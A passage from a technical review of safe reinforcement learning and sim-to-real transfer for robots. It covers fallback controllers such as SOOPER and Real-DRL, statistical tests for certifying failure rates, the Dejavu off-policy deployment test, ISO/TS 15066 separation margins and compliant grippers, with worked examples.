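where Δ(η) is the reduction in expected cost from the extra caution, ε(N) is the average error in z after N recorded steps, and L limits how steeply cost rises with that error. In the earlier example, where an error of 0.1 in the friction estimate could add 2 to the cost, the extra caution must reduce the expected cost by 2. Once the error shrinks to 0.02, a reduction of 0.4 is enough.

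The researchers tested this only in simulation, on a driving task and a navigation task with a cost limit of 10. They simulated deployment by changing the simulator's physical settings, often beyond the training range. The table gives average results for the navigation task.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training in one simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 |
| Domain randomization | 83.2 | 35.9 |
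| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 |
| Encoder, no extra caution | 54.2 | 10.1 |
| Encoder with extra caution | 49.6 | 8.9 |

Most of the reduction in cost came with the encoder, and the extra caution brought the average under the limit. Without the extra caution, the cost started above the limit and fell as the robot gathered data. The comparison may be unfair to SPiDR, because the researchers varied the training simulators much more widely than As and colleagues did. The researchers note that wide variation can make SPiDR overcautious.

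The theoretical guarantee applies only if the real environment is within the training range and the policy is safe there when z is correct. Outside that range, the policy may still be safe. In the driving task, the brakes had 0.5 to 1.0 times their nominal force in training and 0.2 to 0.5 times at deployment, but the average cost was 16.8, still below the limit of 20.

Even within the range, the theorem shows only that a safe value of η exists after some minimum number of real steps, so it doesn't cover the start of deployment, when the robot has the least real data. For that period, the program uses a starting value calibrated in simulation. The theory also assumes that the environment stays the same. If a dry road suddenly becomes icy, older data will make the estimate wrong, and the researchers leave detecting such changes to future work.

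### Learning within a known geometric limit

The remaining methods let the policy itself keep learning on the robot. This is easiest to do safely when engineers can write the constraint as an equation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) builds a set of actions that keep the robot on the constraint manifold, which is the set of all safe robot configurations. The learning algorithm can then try any of these actions. The researchers used the method to train a physical robot arm to play air hockey.

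Suppose an arm must keep its mallet at table height, and in its current position, joint 1 raises the mallet by 0.4 m per radian and joint 2 by 0.2 m per radian. The height stays constant if the joint speeds satisfy

0.4 q̇₁ + 0.2 q̇₂ = 0

so joint 2 must turn twice as fast as joint 1 in the opposite direction. The algorithm chooses only the speed of joint 1, and whatever it chooses, the mallet stays level.

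The method requires engineers to know the constraint and the arm's geometry in advance. If joint 2 actually raises the mallet by 0.25 m per radian, turning joint 1 at 1 radian per second will push the mallet into the table at 0.1 m/s, unless the controller measures the height and corrects it. The method also can't enforce a limit that nobody can write down, such as how far a person will step aside.

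### Falling back on a simulation-trained policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which uses a cautious policy instead of an equation for the safe set. This policy is trained in simulation or on existing recordings and is already safe on the real robot. A new policy explores, and the cautious one takes over whenever continuing to explore might exceed the cost budget.

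To decide when to switch, SOOPER learns a model of the robot's motion from real data. The model is a group of neural networks, and their disagreement σ indicates how uncertain the prediction is. SOOPER uses the model to estimate the cost of taking action a in state s and following the cautious policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ ( c(sₖ, aₖ) + λσ(sₖ, aₖ) ) ]

The λσ term makes the estimate pessimistic wherever the model is uncertain. At each step t of a real episode, SOOPER then does the following:

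1. The new policy proposes an action.
2. SOOPER adds the discounted cost so far in the episode to γᵗQ(s, a).
3. If the total is below the budget d, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it follows the cautious policy.

Suppose the budget is 5, γ is 0.99 and the robot has accumulated a cost of 2 by step 50. If Q is 4 for the proposed action, the total is 2 + 0.605 × 4 = 4.42, so the robot may take it. If Q is 6, the total is 5.63, so the cautious policy takes over.

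This works because each check includes the cost of switching to the cautious policy at the next step. If SOOPER rejects the next proposal, the robot carries out the plan whose cost it has just checked. By the main theorem, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, including the earliest.

Between real episodes, the new policy trains inside the learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid triggering a switch to the cautious policy when it can earn more by staying in control.

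The new policy also receives a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. Real data from those states reduces the disagreement and therefore the pessimistic cost, so SOOPER can allow more actions. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average reward lost per episode, compared with always using the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

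In a test of SOOPER, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator, and the new one learned from real driving. The controller made 60 decisions per second, with delays in both the motors and the motion-capture system. Across five runs with different random seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and the final reward was about twice that of the cautious policy.

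For a second set of five runs, the team trained a new cautious policy on 25,000 steps of real data, roughly ten minutes of driving, recorded using the simulation-trained policy. SOOPER again improved on the cautious policy and stayed within the limit. Each result is an average over five runs on one car, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The cautious policy must meet the budget on the real robot, and its expected cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget. The second condition matters because the cautious policy might take over from the new policy when the car is moving at a speed the cautious policy has never driven.

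If the cautious policy isn't safe, the guarantee fails. Even if real data reveal the problem, SOOPER can only hand control to that same policy. Wendl and colleagues tested policies with different levels of caution, but all were cautious enough. In simulation, they also added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within the limit even though the cautious policies had been trained without these disturbances, so a sufficiently cautious policy can handle some unexpected errors.

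The guarantee also requires the real robot's behaviour to stay within the model's stated uncertainty. This may not hold, because the neural networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong, particularly in states the robot has never visited. The guarantee covers only the expected cost of an episode, so a rule that the car must never touch a tyre would need a different method, which the researchers leave to future work.

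### Learning from a physics-based teacher

*Real-DRL* uses a backup controller based on equations of motion instead of a learned policy. It builds on the Simplex design, but the learned controller (the student) also trains on what the backup controller (the teacher) does in dangerous situations.

Engineers set limits on the robot's state and define a smaller region inside them where the student may act freely. Suppose a robot's body must stay within 10 cm of its target height. The teacher might take over at 6 cm and aim to bring the error down to 3 cm. The 4 cm between the takeover point and the limit allows for delays in sensing, computing and moving. Once the body is back in the smaller region, the student regains control.

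The teacher updates a simple model of the robot with the latest sensor readings each time it takes over, then computes a controller that keeps the state within the limits. The student stores these rescues separately from its own experience and trains on more of them when the robot is close to a limit. With one choice of settings, a batch of five examples includes two rescues when a danger score V is 0.4 and five when V reaches 1. Without this rule, rescues would become rarer in the training data as the student improved.

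Real-DRL kept a physical four-legged robot within its safety limits when the teacher was available. A policy trained in simulation with Phy-DRL, using randomized friction and delays, failed to do so, both when run unchanged and when it continued learning on the robot. The teacher was switched off in episodes 1 and 20 to test what the student had learned. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of learning, the student could stay safe on its own. The robot also withstood kicks, sideways pushes and loads of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back.

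These results come from plots and videos without counts of violations, and one 15-second episode without the teacher is weak evidence of lasting safety. The student's contribution is clearer in a simulated test on icy, uneven ground. The robot completed the course safely in 55.5 seconds with the teacher alone and in 45.3 seconds with Real-DRL, which used 19% less energy. With each of the four other learning methods tested, the robot fell or hit something.

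Unlike SOOPER, Real-DRL doesn't need a learned policy that is already safe, and its limits apply at every moment instead of on average. But its proof holds only if the error in its physical model stays within a known bound. The researchers acknowledge that the error can exceed this bound in unpredictable conditions, and they add a program that estimates the error from the robot's motion and corrects for it. The program can respond only after the error has begun to affect the robot, which may be too late if the robot is already falling.

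### Adapting without a safe fallback

Josifovski and colleagues give the policy more freedom than SOOPER or Real-DRL. They first train a robot arm's policy in varied simulators, then continue training it on the physical arm, where no second controller takes over near a limit. The update rule only reduces cost when the measured cost is clearly above the limit, only increases reward when it is clearly below, and combines both goals when it is close to the limit.

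To keep the policy from forgetting its general skills, they penalise changes to the network's most important parameters:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ(sim))²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ(sim) is its value after simulation training, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the parameter affected the policy's choices in simulation. Parameters that had little effect can change freely to suit the real arm.

In the main experiment, a KUKA arm had to move two joints to reach four targets in turn without exceeding set joint angles. It trained for 100 episodes per target, each up to ten seconds long, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. When the arm trained on reward alone, it learned to move faster, overshot the targets and hit its joint limits, and it did not recover. When it trained on cost as well, the average cost stayed within its limit. The penalty on parameter changes slowed adaptation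 but made the policy better at targets it wasn't currently practising.

In a harder task, the arm had to position a gripper around a box. Continued training removed the remaining safety cost in the final tests and raised the grasping success rate on the real robot from 20% to 60%. With five seeds, that increase could be as few as two additional successful grasps.

The method does not require a policy that is already safe, but it also does not guarantee that the robot will stay safe while it learns. The policy learns about a limit partly by reaching it. A separate stop protects the arm by ending the episode at a joint limit or after a collision. In the reaching task, the joints also moved at no more than 20 degrees per second, and in the grasping task, the joint limits were set 10 degrees inside the mechanical limits. A walking robot has no equally simple way to stop safely.

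Josifovski and colleagues also assume that any change in the real robot stays within the range covered by the training simulators. Their method can't detect when wear or damage takes the arm outside that range, so the policy would keep adapting without warning.

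## Testing a policy before it is deployed

Before a newly trained policy runs near people, someone has to judge whether it will meet its safety limit on the robot that will use it, in the places where that robot will work. The most direct evidence comes from running the policy there under supervision and counting the failures.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. It completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

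p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Ten clean trials give an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. The figure quoted earlier for ten clean drone flights was slightly higher, at 31%, because it is the top of a two-sided interval. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, engineers need 299 clean trials, which take about ten hours at two minutes per trial, including the reset.

| Trials | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
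| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) derive this limit for any number of failures. They note that it matches a classical interval that no method can improve on unless it adds its own randomness. Engineers who want a lower limit from the same number of trials therefore need another source of information.

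The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's real work. Thirty runs in each of ten layouts are not 300 independent trials, because a policy that handles a layout once will probably handle it again. Engineers must also choose the number of trials in advance. If they restart the count after each failure, any policy that usually succeeds will eventually pass.

Testing several policies causes a similar problem. If ten policies each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, each has nearly a 5% chance of completing 299 clean trials, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Vincent and colleagues show that choosing among candidates requires a correction. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% error probability by the number of candidates, which here raises the requirement to 528 clean trials for each policy.

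### Checking the result after every trial

A betting test lets engineers look at the results as often as they like and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, explain it through an imaginary gambler. To test the claim that the failure rate is at least m, the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the rate is lower. Each trial multiplies the capital by

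1 + λ(m − Y)

where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is the stake, which the gambler chooses before the trial. If the claim is true, the bets do not make money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, engineers can reject the claim with 95% confidence, whenever that happens.

For m = 1% and the highest allowed stake, 1/(1 − m), the capital reaches 20 after 299 clean trials, the same number as before, but a single failure reduces it to zero. With half that stake, the gambler needs 595 clean trials to reach 20, but a failure only halves the capital, and about 138 more clean trials make up for it.

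The same test works for costs if engineers first divide them by the highest possible cost, so that they lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the budget is 3 and an episode's cost can reach 100. A general bound on expected cost from Vincent and colleagues would need 1,665 episodes with zero cost to show that a policy meets the budget, while a betting test at half stakes would need 196.

### Verifying a policy in simulation

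Hundreds of trials are easy to run in a simulator. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses them to find a safe operating region, a set of starting states from which a policy almost always stays within its limits. The paper applies the method to a cart that balances a pole and to a drone. The limits for the cart include staying within 0.35 m of the centre and keeping the pole within 0.8 radians of upright.

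1. Engineers write a simplified linear model of the robot and compute a basic controller for it. They also compute an ellipsoid of starting states from which this controller provably stays within the limits of the linear model.
2. A training program tries small random changes to a neural network's parameters and moves them in the directions that work best on a small set of difficult starting states.
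3. A checking program draws new starting states at random from the ellipsoid and simulates a run from each. If a run breaks a limit or scores too low, its starting state joins the training set and training resumes.
4. Once a full check finds no failures, the program lengthens the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the process. If it can't find a policy that passes, it goes back to the last one that did and stops extending that axis.

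Curcio and colleagues set both the allowed failure rate and the allowed chance of error to 1%. A run of 459 simulations without a failure meets both limits because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The 99% confidence applies only to a single check. If the program checked 50 policies that each failed slightly more than 1% of the time, the chance of wrongly passing at least one would be up to 39%. The program starts each check afresh, but Curcio and colleagues do not mention a correction for repeated checks.

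The final regions were 6.14 times the volume of the initial ellipsoid for the cart and 224 times for the drone. The difference is mostly due to the number of dimensions. The cart's state has four variables and the drone's has twelve, so in both cases the average axis grew by about 57%.

The table shows how often policies broke a limit in simulation when they started from the enlarged regions.

| Training method | Cart and pole | Drone |
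| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 20.2% | 18.7% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 7.1% | 54.1% |
| Reward for moving towards a stable state | 7.2% | 15.0% |
| Learned correction to the linear controller | 8.4% | 40.7% |
| Training with repeated checks | no failures found | no failures found |

The comparison favours the new method because it kept training until it passed this test. It also used far more computing power. On the cart, it used up to 1,000 processor cores for about 2.5 hours, while the other methods used one core for about four hours.

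### What the hardware trials added

Curcio and colleagues then ran the linear controller and two verified policies on a physical cart and drone, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. They had trained one of the verified policies with noise in its observations and actions. This policy usually settled fastest on the cart. Without the fan, it settled from 0.28 m off-centre in 85 time steps, while the policy trained without noise took 941. The policy trained with noise also tracked the drone's course most accurately, both with and without the fan. The linear controller failed on the drone when the fan was on.

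The policies from the first stage of training had also passed the same check, for the smaller initial region. On the physical cart, the policy trained without noise failed to balance the pole, while the one trained with noise succeeded. For the drone, both first-stage policies failed in Gazebo, the more detailed simulator.

Curcio and colleagues' results support using the size of the verified region as one sign of a policy's quality. They don't support the paper's conclusion that a large region is essential for zero-shot transfer, because one policy with a small region did transfer. The paper reports tracking errors and completion times on hardware but not how often each policy broke a limit, so the trials can't confirm the 1% failure rate.

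### A certificate for the simulator

The linear controller and the first-stage cart policy both failed on hardware after passing a formal test in a model. Their starting states or the fan may have taken them outside the conditions the tests covered. Even within those conditions, a test in simulation shows only how a policy behaves in that simulator. A million simulated runs without a failure would lower the upper limit on the simulated failure rate to 3 in a million, but would provide no evidence of how the policy handles a motor delay that the simulator omits.

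Vincent and colleagues state that their guarantees for simulated runs hold only if the simulator matches reality exactly, which they acknowledge never quite happens. They also give versions that tolerate a chosen amount of mismatch. For example, if the outcomes of simulated and real runs differ by a total variation distance of 0.1, a policy that fails in 1% of simulated runs could fail in up to 11% of real ones. The engineer has to supply the 0.1, which can't be determined from simulation alone. Guarantees for imitation learning have the same weakness, as Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop*.

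Another option is to certify the network itself, which does not depend on simulated motion. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a navigation system with a small safety network that takes lidar readings as input. A verification program certified the network's outputs as safe for 77.1% of the possible inputs, and a shield takes over for the rest. On a physical wheeled robot, the shield was active in 7.8% of time steps. The certificate applies to the physical robot because it runs the same network as in simulation, but it holds only if the sensors are correctly calibrated, and it can't ensure that the wheels grip when the network commands a stop.

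### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Simulated trials can still help if engineers measure how far they are from real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, introduce a method called SureSim that does this with a small number of paired trials. In each pair, the robot and the simulator run the same policy in matching scenes. The estimate of the real average is

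(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ Fⱼ

where Yᵢ is the real outcome of pair i and Fᵢ is the simulated one. The first sum covers the n pairs and the second covers all N simulated scenes. The second term is the simulator's average, and the first corrects its bias.

Suppose a robot collides in 4% of 10,000 simulated layouts. Engineers pick 60 of those layouts at random and rebuild them physically. The physical robot collides in six of the 60, and the simulated robot collides in three. The correction is (6 − 3)/60, or 5 percentage points, so the estimated real collision rate is 9%.

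Whether this is more precise than the real trials alone depends on where the simulated collisions occurred.

| Method | Estimated collision rate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 real trials only | 10% | 3.9 points |
| Combined, with the three simulated collisions among the six real ones | 9% | 2.8 points |
| Combined, with the three simulated collisions in other layouts | 9% | 5.0 points |

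Adding simulations improves the estimate if the simulator predicts individual outcomes well, because the differences between real and simulated outcomes then vary less than the real outcomes. Otherwise, it makes the estimate worse. In both cases, SureSim computes its interval with a betting method that remains valid for a small number of trials.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. For one policy, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulations, SureSim narrowed the 90% interval by about 14%, from a width of 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate that SureSim needed over 25% fewer hardware trials than hardware testing alone would need for an equally narrow interval.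 For another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%.

When the researchers left out the hardest starting position for the second policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. Extra simulations also stop helping after a point, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of pairs. In one test that ran up to 50,000 extra simulations, the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000.

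These scores measured progress on the task, and safety violations may be harder to predict. In the arm trials by Peng and colleagues, simulated and real violation rates barely correlated. Those trials compared averages across conditions, whereas SureSim depends on agreement between individual runs. Still, the result is a reason to measure the correlation before running thousands of simulations. Rare failures are also a problem. If the policy fails in 1% of real runs and the simulator predicts none of those failures, pairing gives no improvement.

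Pairing can also be impractical, because the same policy may succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same start, and rebuilding each scene in a simulator takes work. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses 3D reconstructions of real scenes to create the simulated half of each pair. *X4Val* (2026) avoids exact pairs by training a neural network to predict real outcomes from simulated and other data. Chen and Weng note that its guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples, which is a drawback when hardware trials are scarce.

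Chen and Weng use simulators only to choose the gambler's stakes. Each simulator predicts the average result and how much results will vary. After each real trial, the program gives more weight to the simulators that predicted it well. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wider interval, but the guarantee still holds because the gambler's capital changes only with real outcomes.

In tests that included a humanoid following commands and a four-legged robot struck by a pendulum, this method narrowed the intervals by about half on average compared with other valid methods. With ten or fewer trials, the gain was only about 10%. Many of the "simulators" were simple probability distributions that did not model any robot, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a wide range of reasonable guesses about the result, and that a detailed simulator isn't always necessary.

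### Judging a new policy from an old policy's data

All of these methods except pure simulation require running the new policy on the robot before anyone knows whether it is safe. In their November 2026 paper, Tangri and Calliess avoid this with a method called Dejavu. It assumes a safe policy already controls the robot and uses recordings of that policy to estimate the new policy's cost.

The estimate relies on both policies choosing actions at random, with known probabilities. If the new policy would choose some action twice as often as the current one, recorded steps with that action count double. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of how the robot and its surroundings respond. The responses are the same for both policies, so they cancel out when one probability is divided by the other. Nobody needs to know the robot's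 dynamics. The expected cost of the new policy is

C_real(π_new) = E_old[ Σₜ γᵗ ρₜ cₜ ]

where E_old is the average over runs of the current policy. The weight ρₜ is the product, over all steps up to t, of the new policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the current policy's.

Suppose a robot passes a person in two steps and can take each step fast or slowly. Each fast step brings it too close and adds a cost of 1. The current policy chooses "fast" with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.4. The ratio of the new probability to the current one is therefore 0.4/0.2 = 2 for a fast step and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for a slow step. The table shows what 100 typical runs of the current policy would contribute, with no discount.

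| Recorded actions | Runs | Weighted cost per run | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, fast | 4 | 2 + (2 × 2) = 6 | 24 |
| Fast, slow | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Slow, fast | 16 | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | 24 |
| Slow, slow | 64 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 80, or 0.80 per run. This is the new policy's true expected cost, because it takes two steps and each is fast with probability 0.4. The current policy's expected cost is 0.40. With a budget of 0.6, the recordings would show that the new policy is unsafe without the robot having to run it.

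The method can't evaluate actions that the current policy never takes. Long runs are also a problem because ten fast steps in a row would give a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a few rare runs would dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalise new policies during training for differing greatly from the current one, and cap each weight at about 2.72.

### The deployment test

Dejavu repeats the following procedure for each new policy:

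1. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from the current policy, and then freeze it.
2. Compute the candidate's weighted cost for each recorded run of the current policy.
3. Bet against the claim that the candidate's expected cost is over budget. If the capital reaches the required level, deploy the candidate and start a new set of recordings.
4. Otherwise, record more runs of the current policy and continue betting. If the candidate reaches a data limit or has little chance of passing, refuse it and keep the recordings for the next candidate.

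Errors in the simulator can produce bad candidate policies, but the test uses only real data. A poor simulator therefore wastes recordings without weakening the guarantee.

The test can still require a lot of data. If w is the highest possible weighted cost, d is the budget and C is the candidate's real cost, the average number of runs needed is at least about

2 ln(1/α) × (w − d)/(d − C)

where α is the allowed chance of error. For the HalfCheetah runner, w is about 272 and d is 5. In the first test α is 0.01875, so a candidate with a cost of 3 needs at least 1,060 runs on average. At 1,000 steps per run and 50 steps per second, that is nearly six hours of operation. A candidate with a cost of 4 needs twice as much data, and one exactly on budget has no spare room that the test could detect. A policy that training has pushed close to its limit is therefore the hardest kind to approve.

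### One error budget for all updates

If every test had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, the chance of approving at least one would grow with each update. Tangri and Calliess instead set a single limit of 7.5% on the chance that any update is ever unsafe. They allot half of it to the first policy in use, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. These fractions never add up to more than one, so the total stays within 7.5% however many updates follow.

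Half of the first release, 1.875%, goes to the first test, and the rest is reserved for later candidates in case the first candidate fails. If the first candidate passes, its 1.875% carries over to the next test, which also receives part of the new release, for a total of 2.7%. If the first candidate fails, the next one gets only 0.94%, and the one after that 0.31%.

The allowance can be passed on to later tests because the guarantee covers the chance of at least one unsafe deployment. If the approved policy is safe, the test has not made the error the allowance was meant to cover. If the policy is unsafe, at least one unsafe deployment has already happened, and later tests can't change that.

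Dejavu also fixes the allowances before collecting any recordings, and the candidates may not depend on those recordings. Otherwise, training could favour a policy that looks safe only in those recordings. Engineers therefore can't refit the simulator to the current policy's recordings and then test the resulting candidates on the same recordings. They would have to refit it to data from an earlier policy.

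### Results in a simulated "production" environment

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on HalfCheetah, PointGoal and IcyLake, the three benchmarks they also used for SPiDR, with 20 random seeds on each. The "production" environment was a simulation, and Dejavu has not yet controlled a physical robot.

On all three benchmarks, the share of seeds with an unsafe policy stayed within the promised 10% (7.5% for updates plus 2.5% for the starting policy). Dejavu earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe (SPiDR and an older deployment test called high-confidence policy improvement). The older test hardly improved on the starting policy. Constrained policy optimisation, which trained directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but often deployed unsafe policies.

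Twenty seeds are too few to check the 10% guarantee. Even with no unsafe deployments in 20 runs, the upper limit on the true rate would be 14%. The case for the guarantee therefore depends mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

Dejavu's improvement also took an average of 9.57 million production steps per seed on HalfCheetah, which would take a physical robot 53 hours at 50 steps per second. A robot that already works all day could collect this data as part of its job, but a laboratory robot that needs a person to reset it probably could not.

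### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof requires a starting policy that is already safe. Engineers can test that policy with the same betting method, but they have to run it to do so. With a budget of 5, a maximum cost of 100 and an allowed error of 2.5%, the test needs at least 142 runs, even if no run incurs any cost. Tangri and Calliess used 256 runs on the two robot tasks. Dejavu therefore makes later updates safer to introduce but doesn't remove the risk of the first deployment.

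The weights must also stay below the cap, but they did not always do so in the experiments. In the two-step example, the run with two fast steps has a weight of 4 at the second step. Capping it at 2.72 lowers the estimated cost from 0.80 to 0.75. With a budget of 0.78, the test could then approve a policy that is actually over budget.

The average weight at any step should be exactly 1. Tangri and Calliess call the average after capping the retained mass, and in the example it is 0.95 at the second step. Any value below 1 means that the cap has removed some weight and the estimate may be too low. By their formula, the largest possible underestimate is

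c_max Σₜ γᵗ (1 − retained mass at step t)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the average retained mass they report, as if the loss were the same at every step.

| Benchmark | Budget | Average retained mass | Largest possible underestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| PointGoal | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| IcyLake | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

The possible error is about as large as the budget on two tasks and four times the budget on HalfCheetah. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the early steps count most and weights have had little time to grow by then, and because the error reaches its maximum only if the capped runs incur the maximum cost. In separate evaluation runs, the deployed policies mostly stayed within budget. But the proof does not strictly cover these experiments, because it assumes a retained mass of 1. Adding the possible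 error to the estimated cost would restore the guarantee, but then no candidate could pass on HalfCheetah.

The test is also meant to allow for costs after the end of a recording. For IcyLake, which has 100-step recordings, the formula gives an allowance of 36.6, far more than the budget of 1.4. Tangri and Calliess presumably set it to zero because each episode ends at step 100, but they don't explain this.

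On a physical robot, the recorded costs would also have to be correct, because any violation the sensors miss lowers the estimated cost of the new policy.

Finally, the robot and its surroundings must not change, and each run must start independently from the same range of conditions. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many working systems operate continuously without resets and change over time. Suppose a walking robot's feet wear smooth over several weeks of recording. The early runs then come from a robot with better grip than the one that will receive the update, so a policy that now makes the robot slip may pass the test. Even the policy already in use may no longer be safe, and Dejavu does not retest it.

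## Safety margins, compliant hardware and independent stops

A robot whose policy passed every test can still encounter a floor, a table or a person unlike any in the trials. Some protections limit the harm even then, because they don't depend on what the policy has learned. A separate controller can stop the robot before it gets too close to people, soft parts can give way on contact, and fixed limits can cap the robot's speed and force.

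### Building a distance margin

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a formula for the distance a moving robot must keep. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed the specification. The protective separation distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose an arm moves its tool at 1 m/s. The safety system reacts in 0.1 s, and the arm then slows at 2.5 m/s², stopping 0.4 s after it starts to brake. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification assumes the person is moving straight towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The other values are illustrative.

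| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S_h | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m |
| S_r | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Error in the arm's own position | 0.02 m |
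| S | Total | 2.07 m |

C is large here because a laser scanner near the floor detects legs, and a person's hand may already be well ahead of them. The distance is measured between the nearest parts of the arm and the person. In the drone trials described earlier, it was measured from the robot's centre, which ignores how far the rotors extend.

When the separation falls below 2.07 m, the safety controller stops the arm. The calculation assumes that the arm is heading straight for the person, so the distance doesn't depend on whether the policy has learned to avoid people. But 2.07 m is too short if the policy can speed up the arm during the 0.1 s before braking starts. If the arm can accelerate at 5 m/s², it reaches 1.5 m/s in that time and needs a separation of 2.67 m. Engineers therefore have to base the calculation on the highest speed the arm could reach, or cap the speed outside the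 policy.

The margin also depends on accurate inputs. If the stopping time comes from a simulator and the real arm brakes half as hard, the required distance is 2.91 m, which is 0.84 m more than the calculated margin. The arm's longer braking distance accounts for only 0.20 m of that difference. The other 0.64 m is the distance the person walks during the extra time the arm takes to stop. Measuring stopping time on the physical arm, at full speed and with the heaviest load it will carry, avoids this error. No margin helps if the sensor fails to detect the person.

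### What a larger margin costs

The next table uses the same values except for the arm's speed. The last column is for a person standing 2.5 m from the arm's base.

| Tool speed | Required separation | How far the arm may reach towards the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.33 m | 1.17 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.55 m | 0.95 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.07 m | 0.43 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 3.41 m | not at all |

Suppose instead that the person works 1.5 m from the nearest part of the arm. The arm may then move at about 0.45 m/s. If an engineer adds 0.20 m to the margin to allow for unknown errors, the permitted speed drops by about half, to 0.22 m/s, and a movement of 0.6 m takes 2.8 s rather than 1.3 s.

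A better sensor can recover much more than that. If an overhead camera system detected hands as reliably as the floor scanner detects legs, C might fall from 0.85 m to 0.10 m, and the arm could move at about 1.15 m/s with the person in the same place.

Even a very slow arm in the first setup needs 1.13 m, so this method can't be used for handing someone a tool. For tasks that involve contact, engineers have to limit the harm that contact does.

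### A gripper made soft after training

Compliance is the tendency of a part to give way when pushed. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, used compliance to counter small contact errors that remain after domain randomization. The policy learned to pick up and lift objects in a simulator with only rigid bodies. The researchers then fitted a compliant gripper to the physical robot without changing the training.

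In one test, the real table was 6 mm higher than in training.

| | Rigid gripper | Compliant gripper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Achieved a lift | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Triggered a safety stop | 53.3% | 16.7% |

All four percentages are consistent with 30 trials per gripper. With that many trials, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 0.6% of the time for safety stops and about 7% of the time for lifts. The evidence for fewer stops is stronger than the evidence for more lifts. In the other tests, which included unfamiliar object shapes, compliance generally improved both performance and safety.

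If no run both lifted the object and triggered a stop, the share of runs that did neither rose from 10% to 20%. Some of the avoided stops may have become missed grasps, which are still better than pressing into a table.

A soft gripper reduces the force that a position error produces. Suppose a rigid gripper and its arm together give way by 1 mm for every 50 N. If a policy commands a position 6 mm below the real surface, the gripper presses on the table with 300 N. A soft gripper that adds 1 mm of movement for every 2 N reduces this to about 12 N. It does this without any measurement of the table, and it would do the same if the error came from the camera or from an object thicker than its model. Designers therefore only need to estimate roughly how large the error might be, whatever its cause.

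Softness also reduces the force of an impact. For a mass m that hits a fixed surface at speed v, with a combined stiffness k and no further push from the motors, the peak force is

F = v√(mk)

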